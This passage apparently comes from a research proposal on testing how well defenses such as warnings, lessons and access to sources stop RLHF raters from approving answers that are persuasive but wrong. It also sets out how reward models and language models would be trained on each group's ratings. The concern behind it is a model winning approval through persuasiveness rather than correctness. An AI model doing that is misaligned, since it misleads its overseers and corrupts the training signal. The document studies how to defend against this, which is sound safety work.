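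For language models, such a study could randomly assign raters to no defense, a general warning, a lesson on checkable errors, source material with tools, or the lesson and the source material together. Another group could see an authorship label, to confirm that it changes nothing. All the raters would judge the same answers to questions with known solutions, such as programs with thorough tests. The researchers would need correct and incorrect answers in both plain and persuasive versions, so that they could estimate two separate weights:

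P(rater prefers A) = σ( α[q(A) − q(B)] + β[s(A) − s(B)] )

A useful defense would lower β, the weight on persuasiveness, relative to α, the weight on quality. Pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in persuasiveness would help measure β directly.

Raters would work for several weeks, and some pairs would reappear late in the study to show whether the effect had faded and how consistent each rater was. The researchers should set the rule for excluding inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Judgments of harmfulness depend more on values than judgments of whether a program works, so the change might be smaller here, but the effect of an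 exclusion rule chosen afterward could easily be mistaken for the effect of a defense.

The researchers would then fit a separate reward model to each group's judgments and train copies of the same language model against each reward model. They would need several training runs per group because results can vary by chance. One additional model, trained on the known solutions, would show how much improvement was possible. New evaluators without any defense would judge the finished models' answers, and the researchers would compare their approvals with the known solutions.

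A cheaper first stage could use simulated raters. *BA-DPO* (2026) plants known biases in annotators' choices to test whether a common training method absorbs them. Researchers could do the same with persuasiveness, setting β to 1 for some simulated raters and 0.5 for others, to find out how effective a defense would have to be to improve the trained model.

The groups should also have equal budgets instead of equal numbers of judgments. Raters who look up sources will finish fewer comparisons than raters who only read a warning, and a developer needs to know which group's scores produce the better model for the same money. If warned raters judge answers more accurately but the model trained on their scores still receives just as many false approvals, the developer should spend the money on checking sources instead.
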